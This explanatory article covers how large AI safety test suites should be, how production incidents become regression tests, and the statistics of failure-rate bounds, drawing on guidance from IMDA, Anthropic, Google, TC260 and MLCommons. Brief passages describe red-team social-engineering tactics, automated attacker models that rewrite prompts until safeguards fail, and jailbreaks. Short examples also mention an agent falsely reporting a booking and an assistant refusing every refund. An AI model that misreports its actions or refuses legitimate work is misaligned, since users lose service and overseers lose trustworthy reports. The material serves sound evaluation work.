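# How large an AI safety test suite must be, and how incidents in use become regression tests

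## What a safety test suite is and what it is asked to show

A safety test suite is a collection of test cases that developers use to check an AI system for unsafe behaviour. They run it before releasing the system, and again when they change the underlying model, its instructions or the tools it can use. The practice comes from software engineering, where programmers have long kept automated checks and rerun them after each change. Testing AI systems this way is harder, mainly because the same input can produce different behaviour and because nobody can list everything that users will type.

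Much of the literature calls this testing "evaluation", or "evals" for short. The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) concentrates on automated evaluations. In these, software grades the responses, often with the help of a large language model (LLM), the type of model behind chatbots.

### A refund assistant as the example

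An online retailer might use a language model as its customer-service assistant, with tools to look up customers and orders, read the refund policy, issue refunds and hand a conversation to a member of staff. Engineers call this assistant an agent because it acts through tools as well as writing replies.

A test case consists of a situation for the assistant to handle and a rule for passing. The situation might include a customer's message asking for a refund on a $40 kettle that has stopped working, her order from 45 days ago, and a policy that allows refunds within 30 days. The assistant passes if it pays nothing and hands the conversation to staff. A run is one attempt by the assistant at the case. The grader decides whether the run passed, and can be a few lines of code that inspect the payment records, a second language model that reads the conversation, or a person.

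The case needs to be paired with a second one, in which the customer bought the kettle ten days ago and the assistant passes only if it refunds exactly $40. Without it, an assistant that refused every refund would get a perfect score. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that one-sided tests lead to one-sided systems. It gives the example of an agent that learns to search the web for almost everything because its developers tested only whether it searched when it should.

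Writing the pass rule is most of the work. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a paper on language models as graders, sets out eight rules for a refund agent of this kind. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, confirm eligibility before any money moves, refund exactly the authorised amount, escalate if the customer is not eligible, pass its tools only information it was given or looked up, and close with a reply supported by its findings. Code can check the refunded amount against the authorised one, but a person or a language model has to judge whether the closing reply claims too much. Anthropic suggests checking the pass rule itself by having two experts in the field judge the same run separately, since they should reach the same verdict.

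There is some disagreement about what to grade. Anthropic's guide advises developers to look mainly at the outcome, meaning the state of the world when the run ends, because an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The guide also cautions against requiring a particular sequence of steps, since agents often find valid routes the test's designer did not foresee. That advice is not enough for refunds. If the assistant pays the right amount to the right person without checking her identity, the outcome is fine but the behaviour is unsafe, because the next person to quote her order number may be a thief. Anthropic's own sample refund test does require a call to the identity-checking tool. A sensible reading is that a grader should ignore the path except for steps that are themselves safeguards.

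Once the retailer opens the assistant to customers, it is in production, or real use. If it then refunds $400 for the $40 kettle, that is an incident, even if a clerk stops the payment in time. The developers fix the cause and write a test case that recreates the situation. If they rerun the case after later changes to check that behaviour that was once right is still right, it becomes a regression test. They may also adopt a release gate, a rule that blocks a new version unless it passes specified tests. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends such "hard gates" where the harm would be severe or irreversible and even rare failures are unacceptable.

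### Why the same case can pass and then fail

A conventional software test that passed yesterday will normally pass today if nobody has changed the program, but the kettle case may not. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain why in *The Token Not Taken*, also using a support agent as their example. A language model writes in small units called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it may then draw one at random according to those probabilities. Most differences between draws are harmless changes of wording, but in an agent a different token can mean a different tool call. The tool then returns different information, and everything after that builds on it. Given the same message, the assistant might ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account in another and recommend escalation in a third.

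Developers can fix the random draws, but test results can still vary between runs. The order database may have changed since the last run, or a tool may time out. The company that hosts the model may process the request in a batch with different requests, which can shift the probabilities slightly before any token is drawn. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the problem to that of flaky tests, which pass or fail with no change to the code, and points out that a developer may be unable to tell whether a failure reflects a real defect, an unlucky draw or something in the environment. According to *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on regression tests for agents, running the agent again after an incident rarely reproduces the sequence of steps that led to the wrong action.

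A pass therefore describes only one run, but repeated runs can estimate *p*, the probability that a run on a given input ends in unsafe behaviour. If *w* is the share of real conversations that begin with that input, the assistant's failure rate in production is the sum of *w* × *p* over all the inputs that customers send. No developer knows all the inputs or their shares, but the formula helps show what different suites measure.

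### Estimating, finding and comparing

Developers often expect one suite to estimate how often the system fails, find unknown kinds of failure, and detect when a new version is worse than the old one. Each of these jobs needs a different selection and number of cases.

To estimate the failure rate, a suite must contain different kinds of cases in roughly the proportions found in real use. Suppose 95% of the retailer's conversations come from customers asking about their own orders, and the assistant mishandles 0.1% of these. The other 5% come from people writing on someone else's behalf, and the assistant mishandles 10% of those. The overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. A tester who rightly suspects trouble with the second group might devote half the suite to it. That suite would be useful for studying the weakness, but about 5% of its runs would fail, more than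 eight times the true rate. The number of cases needed for an estimate depends on how rare the failures are and how precise the estimate has to be.

The search for unknown failures has almost the opposite requirements. Its aim is to find new kinds of failure, where a kind is a group of failures that share a cause or pattern, such as giving one customer's data to another. Once testers have a few examples of a kind, the fiftieth adds little. *ProbeLLM* (2026) automates this search with a program that is scored on finding distinct patterns of failure and enough evidence to support each one, within a fixed number of probes. Test cases should be varied and weighted towards areas where failures seem likely. No number of cases can complete the search, since the next one might always reveal something new, so in practice the budget sets the number.

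*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the two aims conflict by comparing fourteen ways of picking a subset of tasks from ten benchmarks for AI agents. One method sorted tasks into categories and took one from each in turn. With it, 100 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified were enough to estimate the success rate of one agent, GPT 5.2 Codex, to within 0.8 percentage points of its score on the full set, for $47 instead of $225. Another method, which had a language model judge which tasks looked difficult, was much better at exposing failures. Of the tasks it picked, 53.0% produced a failure, compared with 27.4% of tasks picked at random. Because random picks give an unbiased estimate, anyone who took 53.0% as the agent's failure rate would have nearly doubled it. These were common failures to fix software. Where unsafe behaviour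 turns up once in thousands of conversations, random picks would find very little, so the case for a separate, directed search is stronger.

When developers compare two versions, the cases need not mirror real use, because both versions are tested on the same ones and the question is whether *p* has risen on any of them. The cases must cover the behaviour the developers want to protect, and both cases and graders must stay the same between versions. The number of cases needed depends on how small a deterioration the developers want to catch. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 cases a good start for a young product because early changes tend to have large effects. One failed run proves little, for the reasons given above. *CASPER* (2026) treats a single case as too noisy and an average over the whole suite as too coarse, so it looks for regressions in groups of related cases, which it calls slices.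 *AgentAssay* (2026) finds that popular evaluation frameworks measure quality at one point in time and have no formal method for detecting a regression between versions.

### Capability tests and regression tests

Anthropic makes a related distinction between capability tests and regression tests, based on the scores developers should expect. Capability tests measure what a system can do well, and they should start with a low pass rate to give the team something to improve. Regression tests check that the system still handles what it used to handle, so it should pass nearly all of them. A 40% score is ordinary for a new capability suite, but a drop from 100% to 95% on a regression suite is a reason to stop and investigate.

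The same case can serve both purposes at different times. Suppose the retailer's developers write 100 cases in which a fraudster tries to talk the assistant into a refund, and the first version resists in 40. At this stage the cases test whether the assistant can resist at all. The developers improve the instructions and add an identity check, and the score climbs until nearly every case passes. The cases can then "graduate", in Anthropic's term, into the regression suite, where they test whether the assistant still resists reliably.

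Teams that report one average over both types can miss a deterioration. Say the retailer has 100 regression cases, all passing, and 100 capability cases, of which 40 pass, for an average of 70%. If a new version passes 90 regression cases and 55 capability cases, the average rises to 72.5% even though ten protected behaviours have broken. Descript, a video-editing company that Anthropic cites, runs separate suites for quality and for regressions.

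Cases graduate into the regression suite because the system passes them, usually after developers have worked on those cases. A 99% score on the suite is therefore evidence that known repairs have held, not that the assistant fails in only 1% of real conversations.

There is less disagreement about when to rerun the regression suite. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a frozen set of core workflows and past failures and rerunning it automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates, the method of ranking retrieved documents or the document collection changes substantially. Graders look for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal or a new leak of sensitive data, and ignore differences in wording.

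### Fixed benchmarks and red teaming

A suite's quality depends on its cases, and IMDA distinguishes two methods of supplying them. In benchmarking, testers give the system a standard set of prompts, compare its responses with reference answers or criteria written beforehand, and compute a score. This suits what IMDA calls "known knowns", the risks and tricks that the testers have already thought of. In red teaming, people or programs search for failures and adapt as they go. A red teamer testing the refund assistant might pose as a courier and, when that fails, return as the customer's distressed son. IMDA also counts harmless but confusing requests, of the sort that ordinary users send, as red teaming.

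Programs can do much of this searching. In the method IMDA describes, an attacking language model sends a prompt, scores the reply and rewrites the prompt until the target's safeguards fail. Prism Eval, a testing company, used such a tool on the customer-service chatbot of Changi Airport in Singapore, covering six categories of unwanted behaviour, including hate and illegal activities. In another of IMDA's cases, the testing company Advai examined CheckMate, a WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams. Advai started with existing benchmarks for a quick first look, including 300 samples from one collection and 100 from another, then wrote 386 adversarial prompts by hand to suit the service. IMDA concludes that the tailored tests were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate, though its summary gives no failure counts for comparing them with the benchmarks.

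Benchmarks can test longer conversations, although IMDA holds that they cater only to single exchanges and that longer conversations call for red teaming. Anthropic describes τ-Bench and its successor, two benchmarks in which a language model plays a customer through a whole conversation with a retail or airline agent. The important difference between a benchmark and red teaming is that a benchmark's cases are settled in advance. Testers can therefore run the same cases on the next version and compare the results, and if the cases also resemble real use, they can estimate a failure rate. A red team changes its approach according to what it sees, which makes it good at finding failures, but its success rate reflects its own skill and persistence as much as the system's safety. Developers can combine the two methods by turning a red team's discovery into a fixed case.

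The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also describes automated benchmarks as a common measuring instrument that cannot meet every objective of evaluation. Formal standards are at an early stage. Singapore proposed an international standard on benchmarking and red teaming in April 2026, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists it as an approved work item with a working-group draft. The Starter Kit leaves agents such as the refund assistant to future work. IMDA is developing separate guidelines for them, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a release from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI.

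### Two questions

Developers have to decide how many cases to write, and published guidance often gives a figure, such as IMDA's 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic. A figure is easy to put in a contract or a release gate and easy to audit, but it does not guarantee coverage, the share of the relevant risks or situations that the suite exercises. The retailer could write fifty versions of the late kettle case and never test a stranger with someone else's order number. The first question is whether a fixed minimum number of critical cases, those aimed at the failures that would do the most harm, gives meaningful coverage. The second is how the suite should change after an incident, such as when the stranger turns up in production and gets the money.

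## Fixed minimum numbers in guidance and standards

Published figures for the size of a test suite range from about ten cases to 12,000, in large part because they count different things. Some cover a whole suite, and others apply to each topic or risk. One range, 100 to 200, is the number of labelled examples a developer needs before trusting a language model as a grader. Most of the figures are advice that a developer can ignore, but in China companies submit test results to the authorities when they register a generative AI service.

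### Rules of thumb for developers

Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 cases mainly to get teams started, because it has seen teams put off testing when they believed they needed hundreds. The cases should be simple and recreate real failures. A team whose product is already in use can find these failures in its bug tracker and support queue, and should start with those that affect users most.

A suite of this size can show the large effects of early changes. If new instructions raise the refund assistant's score from 15 correct cases out of 40 to 30, the suite is big enough to show the improvement. If a later change doubles the rate of wrong refunds from 1% to 2%, 40 cases may well not reveal it. Anthropic accepts that mature agents may need larger and harder suites. Its argument also applies less well to safety than to general quality. If a new assistant falls for obvious fraud half the time, 40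 cases will expose that, but some of the most serious failures are rare from the start.

Husain and Shankar (2026) give a separate figure for each stage of the work in *How many examples do I need for an eval?* They advise developers to start by reading about 100 varied records of real sessions and noting what went wrong. Developers should annotate at least the first 30 themselves before asking a coding agent to find similar failures, because the agent's early guesses can bias their judgement. They should continue past 100 as long as new records reveal new kinds of failure or change their view of the old ones.

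The range of 100 to 200 applies to the next stage, in which developers check a model they want to use as a grader. An expert labels 100 to 200 examples of each kind of failure as passes or failures. Developers may put 10–20% of these in the grader's instructions as illustrations. They use 40–45% to refine the grader and the remaining 40–45% for one final test. Husain and Shankar would like each of the two larger groups to contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures, "when possible". Each group then needs at least 60 examples but gets at most 45% of the total, so 100 examples are too few and a team needs about 135.

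Husain and Shankar's figure of "100 to 200 per failure mode" refers to examples used to check whether the grader agrees with the expert, however often the assistant fails. It is not a minimum size for a safety suite. If code can do the grading, they set no number and ask for passing and failing examples of every condition, plus the important edge cases. A check that the refund equals the authorised amount might need only a handful of examples. The suite that developers rerun after each change often grows to 100 cases or more, but Husain and Shankar think coverage determines its final size.

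Google's *Run evaluations*, part of its guidance for Chrome developers, sets a number for each layer of testing. Its example is ThemeBuilder, an application that writes a motto and picks colours for a company's website. Checks written as code get 10 to 30 handmade inputs. Checks that need a language model as grader get about 30, which Google divides into 8 ordinary, 16 awkward and 6 hostile requests. Developers run both sets before merging any change, and stop to fix the problem if a single case fails.

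Google recommends running about 1,000 fixed inputs before a major deployment. It asks for "diversity and volume" at this layer but does not show how it arrived at the figure. Scores can fall because of ordinary variation between runs, but Google assumes that with fixed inputs a drop must mean broken code. Safety can be a strict requirement here too. In the sample scoring code, a case with a toxic motto scores zero however well the colours suit the brand.

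Google adds a final test because a team that adjusts its prompt every day to pass the same 1,000 inputs will eventually fit the application to them. Developers test each release candidate on another 1,000 inputs, which they draw at random from a large unseen pool. They do not deploy it if the scores fall below target.

### Singapore's Starter Kit

IMDA says there is no "magic number", but recommends as good practice at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow, specific topic and 100–200 for a wider one. It says the suite should be large enough to cover the relevant scenarios but small enough for people to review and for the developer to afford. These considerations explain why a suite's size should be limited, but not why the minimum is 30 rather than 15 or 300.

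The guidance does not define a topic, so the minimum number of prompts depends on how the retailer divides up its requests. If it treats refunds as one wide topic, it needs at least 100 prompts. If it treats them as one narrow topic, 30 are enough. If it splits them into three narrow topics, covering late returns, damaged goods and requests on someone else's behalf, it can no longer neglect the last of these, and it needs 90 to 150 prompts in total.

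IMDA tells developers to invest more in finding and including edge cases when risks are higher, which concerns the choice of cases as much as their number. It does not expect a fixed suite to catch very rare failures. In a footnote, it estimates that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category, which might make brute-force testing impractical. The usual calculation gives about 92,000 prompts, so such testing would be harder than IMDA suggests. IMDA recommends red teaming for these failures, and possibly simulations that generate thousands of scenarios.

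IMDA leaves the pass mark to each developer but wants it fixed before testing, so that nobody changes it after seeing the results. The application must have no failures on the benchmark for illegal content, such as terrorist material or the sexual exploitation of children, or for high-stakes topics such as self-harm. IMDA cautions that a pass indicates only that the developer has dealt with the known instances in the benchmark, and that the application may still produce such content in edge cases.

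Where no absolute limit makes sense, developers can compare the application with its previous version, its underlying model, similar products or people doing the same job. They may lower a threshold after testing if they can justify it, for example because a later safeguard will catch the errors.

Litmus, a testing service that the agency GovTech built for Singapore's government, applies these rules. It has 1,600 prompts in categories such as security, specialised advice and political content, and its default threshold of 95% safe responses allows up to 80 unsafe ones. IMDA explains that most users are benign, a few are skilled and persistent, and perhaps no application can withstand every creative attack. Because the prompts are meant to provoke bad answers, a score of 95% does not mean that one in twenty ordinary conversations goes wrong. Agencies can adjust the threshold, but even one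 failure in a high-stakes case, such as harmful specialised advice, should be investigated whatever the overall score.

### China's test question banks

The clearest case of a legally relevant minimum is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. According to SESEC, which reports on Chinese standards for a European audience, the document supports China's Interim Measures on generative AI and sets the standard for the security assessment in their Article 17. Providers assess their service against it themselves or hire an outside agency, and submit the report when they file the service with the authorities.

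TC260 lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to subvert the state and promoting terrorism. Nine concern discrimination. The other 14 include disclosing trade secrets, endangering someone's health, infringing privacy, and giving grossly inaccurate answers in services such as medical information.

The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the rest. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider can divide the other 870 questions among the risks as it chooses. Assessors then draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. The answers must reach 90% in each of three checks, which use human graders, a keyword search and a classification model.

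A 90% mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. TC260 defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any further processing, so filters around the model may still stop some of those answers from reaching a user.

Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture, gender and health. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so it cannot pass by refusing everything. Providers should update the main bank and the bank of questions to refuse at least once a month.

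It is unclear whether the bank sizes are legally binding. The English translation uses "should" for the sizes, the minimums per risk and the monthly updates, and TC260 states that the results for "should" provisions do not affect the overall conclusion of an assessment. The translation uses "shall" for coverage of all 31 risks, the samples and the pass marks. But another clause says that the provider "shall" build a bank that meets the section containing the sizes, so it is arguable whether a provider with 1,500 questions complies.

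If a provider fails one provision, the report concludes that it partially meets the requirements, not that it fails the assessment, and the provider explains the shortfall. Authorities use the document as a reference when judging a service's safety, and a pass does not in itself give permission to operate.

In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued a national standard with the same English title, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect that November. It keeps the bank sizes, minimums per risk, samples, pass marks and monthly updates. The 90% mark stays in the main text, but the bank sizes and samples move to an appendix labelled "for reference". According to its introduction, the standard supports filing and registration, so the figures may still guide what officials expect. Georgetown University's Center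 for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in the Chinese industry.

SAMR now also requires the bank to cover every language the service supports and every type of content it generates, but the minimum is still 2,000 questions. A service that produces text, images, audio and video in Chinese and English has eight combinations to cover. If 50 questions on a risk are spread evenly, each combination gets about six.

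Minimums per risk ensure that the bank covers each risk, but a model can still pass while handling one of them unsafely. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains exactly 50 about terrorism, and the model answers all of those unsafely and the rest safely. A random draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of the 50, so the model will score about 97.5% and pass. If terrorism also accounts for 20 of the 500 questions the model should refuse, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. The model will refuse the other 96% and pass again. Under IMDA's zero-failure rule, one of those unsafe answers would be enough for the model to fail.

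### AILuminate

AILuminate, a benchmark published by the MLCommons consortium, tests general-purpose chat systems on twelve categories of hazard, with more than 24,000 prompts per language. About 12,000 are for practice, and another 12,000 are kept private for the official test. The official test therefore has an average of about 1,000 prompts per category, compared with China's minimum of 20 or 50 per risk.

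MLCommons runs the official test and keeps its prompts private so that developers cannot train a system on them. It designed the practice and official sets to be statistically equivalent in how they cover the hazards, so developers can prepare without seeing the official prompts. The published results include a grade for each hazard as well as an overall grade, so readers can see whether a system with a good overall grade does badly on a particular hazard.

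Even a set of this size misses failures that its prompts are not designed to provoke. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate under standard use. When testers switched to jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, safety fell in every model they tested. More standard prompts would not have revealed this drop. MLCommons is developing a separate jailbreak benchmark. AILuminate has a similar gap in cultural coverage. IMDA recommends it for undesirable content in a Western context and is building other benchmarks for Singapore and Southeast Asia.

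| Source | Figure | What it counts | Pass mark | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20–50 | Cases in a first suite | None for a first suite | Continued development |
| Husain and Shankar | 100–200 | Labelled examples per failure kind | No fixed mark | Use of a model as grader |
| Google | About 30 | Core cases that a model grades | 100% | Merging a code change |
| Google | About 1,000 fixed, then 1,000 fresh | Cases before deployment | Team's targets; safety can be 100% | Deployment |
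| IMDA | 30–50 or 100–200 | Prompts per narrow or wider topic | Developer's choice; no failures on the gravest content | A voluntary claim of baseline safety |
| Litmus, in IMDA | 1,600 | Prompts in all | 95% safe by default | An agency's own decision |
| TC260 and SAMR | 2,000, with 50 or 20 per risk | Questions in the main bank | 90% of at least 1,000 sampled | An assessment used in filing |
| MLCommons | 12,000 | Private prompts per language | Grades | A published rating |

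### The case for a minimum

A minimum number of test cases prevents token testing. Without one, a supplier can try a retailer's refund assistant on five polite questions and report that it passed every safety test. If the retailer's contract requires 100 refund cases, the supplier has to test more thoroughly, and an engineer who wants time for testing can cite that number to a manager who would rather release the product.

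A fixed minimum is also easy to audit. An inspector can count 2,000 questions, confirm that 50 concern terrorism and draw a new sample without judging the suite's quality. That judgment takes expertise, and experts may disagree. A regulator with hundreds of filings to read has good reason to want at least one requirement that it can check quickly and apply equally to everyone.

A zero-failure rule is another reason to set a minimum number of cases. Each extra case is another chance to fail, so a developer who wants to pass has a reason to write fewer. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has about a 74% chance of passing 30 independent cases, but only about a 13% chance of passing 200. Without a minimum, a developer could meet the rule with a single easy question.

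The right minimum depends on when it applies. Anthropic's experience suggests that a large number can discourage teams from starting at all, leaving them without tests in the months when tests are easiest to write. This is a good reason not to require hundreds of cases for a prototype, but a much weaker reason to release a finished product with 20.

### Objections to a minimum

A developer can meet a minimum number with near-duplicates, such as the fifty kettle cases, and language models can now produce these with almost no effort. IMDA itself suggests generating synthetic data from a small seed set when real data are scarce, and Google suggests asking a model to expand a few hand-picked samples. Both want the result to be varied or representative, but counting the cases does not show whether it is.

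Minimums per risk partly address this objection. TC260's minimums prevent a provider from writing 2,000 questions about one subject, and Google's division into ordinary, awkward and hostile inputs has a similar effect. The problem remains within each risk, because 50 questions about terrorism could still be one question in 50 wordings. Both Chinese documents also require the bank to be "representative", which is the right requirement, but checking it requires some measure of breadth.

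A total count also doesn't reflect severity. A case in which the assistant is rude adds one to the total, as does a case in which it gives someone's address to an abusive former partner. Separate minimums for each risk could correct this by setting higher numbers for worse harms, but the Chinese figures do so only in part. They require a minimum of 50 questions on age discrimination and only 20 on endangering someone's physical or mental health. Pass rules handle severity better. Under IMDA's hard gates and Google's veto for toxic output, good results on minor matters can't cancel out a grave failure, however many cases the suite contains.

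The last objection is that people stop when they reach the number. IMDA's range of 30–50 will tend to become 30 in a contract, because 30 is enough to comply and a team then has little reason to write more cases. Husain and Shankar avoid this in their search for failures by pairing the figure of 100 with a rule to continue while the team is still learning from new records. That rule works for a team that wants to learn, but an outsider would struggle to enforce it.

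The Chinese documents instead call for monthly updates, which prevents a provider from building a question bank once and never changing it. But neither TC260 nor SAMR says how many questions must change or requires the new ones to come from incidents. A provider could replace a few questions each month with similar ones and never add a test for a failure that users have already reported.

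## What a number of passed tests shows about the failure rate

Suppose the retailer draws 50 conversations at random from last month's records, runs the refund assistant once on each, and sees no failures. The assistant could still fail fairly often. If its failure rate is 2%, it has a 98% chance of passing each run and a 36% chance of passing all 50. If its failure rate is 10%, its chance of passing all 50 is about 1 in 200.

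The same reasoning gives an upper limit. Call the failure rate *r*. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *r*)^*n*. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would make the result they saw less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one that makes (1 − *r*)^*n* equal to 0.05, which is

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all 50 runs pass, the upper limit on the failure rate *r* is 5.8% at 95% confidence. For *n* passed runs, the limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *r* is close to −*r* when *r* is small. Testers who want 99% confidence can use 4.6/*n*.

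The 5.8% is an upper limit, so the assistant may be far safer than that. The 95% means that testers who use this method on many systems will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular assistant's failure rate is below 5.8%, which depends on what the testers believed beforehand. If they started out thinking every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, they would now put 95% probability on a rate below 5.7%. Someone with good reason to distrust the assistant should want more runs.

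### When some runs fail

If *k* runs fail, the limit is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of *k* or fewer failures. Testers find it by adding the chances of 0 through *k* failures, setting the sum equal to 5% and solving for *r*. For low rates, the shortcut still works with a different numerator: about 4.7/*n* after one failure, 6.3/*n* after two and 7.8/*n* after three.

| Independent runs | Limit with no failures | With one failure | With two failures | Incidents a day at the no-failure limit, with a million uses |
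|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 28.3% | 139,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% | 58,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% | 0.063% | 300 |

One failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate by more than half. A team that sees one failure in 1,000 runs needs about 580 more runs, all passing, to support the 0.3% limit that 1,000 passing runs would have given.

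Developers usually respond to a failure by fixing it and running the suite again. If all 1,000 cases now pass, the fix worked on the failed case and broke none of the others. The developers cannot use the 0.3% limit from the "no failures" column, because they adjusted the assistant to pass one of those cases. To claim that limit, they need the repaired assistant to pass 1,000 new cases.

Each risk also has its own upper limit on the failure rate, which depends on how many tests cover that risk. If a model safely answered China's minimum of 20 questions on endangering someone's health, and those were a random sample of such questions, the limit would be 13.9%. With 30 prompts, the lower end of IMDA's range for a narrow topic, it would be 9.5%. If a model passed all 1,000 cases in a suite spread evenly over ten risks, the limit would be 0.3% for the average across all ten, but about 3% for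 any one of them.

### Small rates and large numbers of users

The last column of the table applies the limits to a service with a million uses a day. After 1,000 clean runs, testers cannot rule out an average of 3,000 incidents a day, and after 10,000 they cannot rule out 300. They would need about three million clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the average is no more than one a day.

Commercial test suites are usually much smaller. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a trial in which 16 specialist firms tested 17 applications, most of them already in use at organisations such as banks and hospitals. The firms spent much of their time deciding what to test and had little left to run tests. Most used a few hundred cases, although two used tens or hundreds of thousands. If 300 tests all pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, which means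 up to 10,000 incidents a day for an application used a million times a day. That limit may be acceptable for an internal tool that staff use 50 times a day if they always check its output.

### The 10,000 prompts in Singapore's guidance

By the same arithmetic, the 10,000 prompts in IMDA's footnote are too few to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. At that rate, the chance that 10,000 independent prompts all pass is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%, so testers would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. They would need 29,956 prompts for a 95% chance and 92,099 for a 99.99% chance.

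IMDA cites the pilot report for the figure. In a guest article there, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI, writes of "catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence" and gives no derivation. IMDA's footnote is wrong as it stands, although Mohiuddin's wording allows a reading on which the figure is right. If an application could only ever receive 10,000 different prompts, and exactly one of them always failed, testers who tried 9,999 of them without repeating any would have a 99.99% chance of finding it. This reading doesn't fit a language model, because users can type anything and the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time. IMDA's term "failure rate" also rules it out.

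The mistake probably comes from expecting a one-in-10,000 failure to turn up once in every 10,000 tries. That is the average, but some sets of 10,000 tries contain two or three failures, and more than a third contain none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar slip in a footnote about a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It equates the chance of at least one harmful output a day with the average number of harmful outputs, which is 1, but the chance is actually 63%.

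The correction matters most to a developer who treats the footnote as a specification, runs 10,000 prompts and reports 99.99% confidence. At that confidence level, 10,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.09%, which is nine times the rate in the footnote.

### Drawing cases from real use

All these limits describe the population from which the testers drew their cases. They apply to production only if the cases follow the pattern of real use, which software engineers call the operational profile. If the retailer has records of past conversations, it can approximate the profile by sampling them at random. Before launch, it has to guess or run a small trial. The profile also changes over time. For example, customers return far more presents in January than in June.

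Critical cases that developers pick by hand do not follow the operational profile. If the retailer's developers write 1,000 fraud attempts and the assistant resists them all, they have good evidence about that sort of fraud, but not that the assistant fails in fewer than 0.3% of real conversations. It may still refund the wrong amount whenever an order arrives in two parcels, which happens every day but nobody thought to test.

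Passing hand-picked cases that are harder than ordinary ones can be even better evidence about ordinary use, but only where failures in both have the same causes. An assistant that withstands an elaborate attempt to claim a stranger's refund will probably withstand a clumsy one. But passing that test is little evidence about failures with a different cause, such as a failure on the two-parcel order, which is not a weaker form of fraud.

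Testers can favour difficult cases and still estimate the real failure rate if they know how strongly they favoured them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of choosing test cases for DistilBERT, a small language model used to judge whether film reviews were positive. On one collection of 1,821 reviews, the model was wrong 7.75% of the time. Random samples of 200 reviews contained about 17 errors on average, which is close to the true rate. A method that favoured reviews on which the model was unsure found about 85, which would suggest an error rate of 43% if the testers did not correct for how the reviews were chosen.

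Because the program had set each review's chance of selection, the researchers could correct for this by giving less weight to the reviews it was more likely to pick. They could not do the same for a case that a developer included because it seemed important, since its chance of selection is unknown. The experiment tested one small model that made frequent errors, so it does not show that the method works for failures that occur once in 10,000 conversations. On these data, plain random sampling was often among the most accurate ways to estimate the error rate.

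Random sampling covers small groups poorly. Suppose 5% of the retailer's conversations come from people writing on someone else's behalf. A random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 of these, and even if they all pass, the upper limit on that group's failure rate is still 5.8%. The retailer could instead draw 1,000 conversations from that group and another 1,000 from everyone else, then weight the two results by 5% and 95%. IMDA asks for a test set that both reflects production and includes the long tail of edge cases. Sampling by group is one way to do both without mistaking the share of failures in the suite for the failure rate in use.

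### A thousand cases from a hundred templates

The limits also depend on the runs being independent, meaning that once the overall failure rate is known, the result of one run doesn't help predict the result of another. Many suites break this condition because developers write a few templates and fill in different names, products and amounts. If the assistant correctly handles a late kettle order, it will probably handle a late toaster order correctly too, so the second case adds little information.

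Survey statisticians measure the loss with a quantity called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. *ρ* is 0 if cases in a group are no more alike than cases from different groups, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose a suite has 1,000 cases, made from 100 templates with ten versions of each, and the correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 cases carry about as much information as 182 independent ones. If all of them pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.6%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 were treated as independent.

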